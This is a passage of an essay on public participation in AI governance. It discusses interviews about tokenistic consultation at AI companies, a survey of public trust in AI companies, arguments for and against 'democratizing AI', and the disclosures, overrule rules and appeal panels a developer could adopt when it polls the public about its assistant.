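For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts about public participation. They concluded that participation in the industry was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described how a company could talk to a few Black people, hear that a product was fine, and treat this as proof of fairness. Participation was also expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies saw little benefit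 in publishing what they had learned.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, and they took place before the Anthropic and OpenAI projects described earlier. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because Groves and colleagues recruited partly among people known to be interested in participation. Even so, most interviewees had little direct experience of it.

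*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) makes a related criticism of American public agencies that use AI in areas such as food assistance and policing. It argues that these agencies have become good at documenting what communities say but don't let those views limit what the agencies can do. They treat participation as a way to get better information rather than to share decisions.

Sherry Arnstein designed her ladder of citizen participation to expose that difference. She classed consultation, the rung where Tahaei and colleagues place surveys, as a form of tokenism. Groves and colleagues put surveys lower still, in the group she called non-participation. Either way, a survey ranks below the rungs on which citizens share or control decisions. But its rank depends on what happens to the answers. A survey whose result takes effect unless an independent panel objects would give people more power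 than a workshop whose report nobody reads.

OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem, saying that a heavily automated process for updating its rules "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people find the automated parts harder to interpret. This is close to Revel and Pénigaud's point about informed consent. But a process run entirely by staff would be easier to understand without giving the public any more control.

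The public is skeptical too. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The result is more believable because Anthropic had no obvious interest in producing it. This is a problem for company-run polls, since people who don't trust a company to make decisions have little reason to trust it to decide what a poll means. But no institution had the trust of a majority, so handing the decisions to someone else would not solve the problem by itself.

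### The case against more participation

Some critics think the search for public input is itself a mistake. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, for five reasons:

- It rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing forms of governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
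- It is morally shortsighted and creates moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

The earlier cases support some of this. Many of an assistant's habits need no mandate, just as a newspaper's recipe column needs none. The 70% who would remove the line about cholesterol drugs are an example of moral shortsightedness. Facebook's argument in 2012 that regulators already held it to account resembles the point about duplication.

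The objections are weaker where existing institutions give little guidance. For example, a law may require a drug's manufacturer to warn patients about grapefruit without settling how often an assistant should mention it. On cost, *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the expense should be compared with the cost of harmful or illegitimate systems. A poll of 1,000 people is also cheap compared with other kinds of participation. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describing eight common skeptical arguments as misconceptions.

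Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic, instead of involving more people in each decision. Anthropic's respondents seem to want something similar. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Polls could still be useful in such a system. A regulator deciding whether to approve a change to the assistant's safety warnings would want to know what people thought of the change, and it would have less reason than the company to favor the answer that was cheapest to build.

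### What the developer should publish

Pollsters already have rules that make it harder to misuse a survey. The code of ethics of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, requires researchers who release results to disclose, among other things:

- who paid for the survey and who conducted it
- the exact wording and order of the questions
- the population, and how the researchers found and recruited the sample
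- the dates and the method of interviewing
- the number of respondents and the precision of the results
- how the researchers weighted and processed the data and checked its quality
- the survey's limitations

Anthropic's appendix to the Public Record covers much of this list, but its note on limitations is much less thorough. The note says that the survey records what Americans believed in late 2025 and that Anthropic is treating it as a baseline. It doesn't discuss the risks of relying on an online panel.

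If a language model conducts the interviews, the developer should publish the model's name and version, its full instructions, the researchers' hypotheses and enough transcripts to check its follow-up questions, just as a pollster would publish a questionnaire. If a model also sorts the answers, the developer should publish the categories and how often human readers agreed with it. Pollsters have begun to work on such questions, as in the 2026 report for AAPOR on the responsible use of AI in surveys.

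All of these items concern how the pollster measured opinion. A company could disclose every one of them without revealing what it plans to do with the results. That is a reasonable gap for an election poll, which doesn't decide anything. When an AI developer polls people about its own product, the same company measures opinion and acts on it, so it needs to publish more:

| Additional item | What it could say for the recipe line |
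|---|---|
| Who may overrule the result | The head of medical safety may keep a warning that most respondents oppose, but must publish a reason within 30 days |
| What the company rejected | 70% wanted to remove the line. The company shortened it instead, because it protects people who were not in the poll |
| How to appeal | Anyone affected, including people without accounts, may ask an outside panel to review the decision |

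Before the developer knows the result, it should name the person who can overrule it. Otherwise it can make an exception whenever it dislikes the result, just as Facebook was able to waive its threshold in 2009. The grounds for overruling should also be narrow, such as "serious risk to people outside the poll," which others can test against evidence. "Product strategy" would be too broad because it could justify overruling any result.

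The list of rejected proposals is most useful when it includes the cost of each one. If the developer accepts all the cheap popular requests and rejects all the expensive ones, its stated safety reasons are less credible.

An appeal matters most to people the poll missed, so the panel has to accept complaints from people without accounts and be able to suspend a rule. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues that the public should be able to raise problems collectively once a system is in use, because its operators can't fully understand its behavior without hearing from people who have dealt with it. If the husband alone reports that a recipe made him ill, the developer can't tell whether the assistant was to blame. If 40 people report the same thing in a month, the panel could restore the old warning at once and order a new poll that includes people like them.
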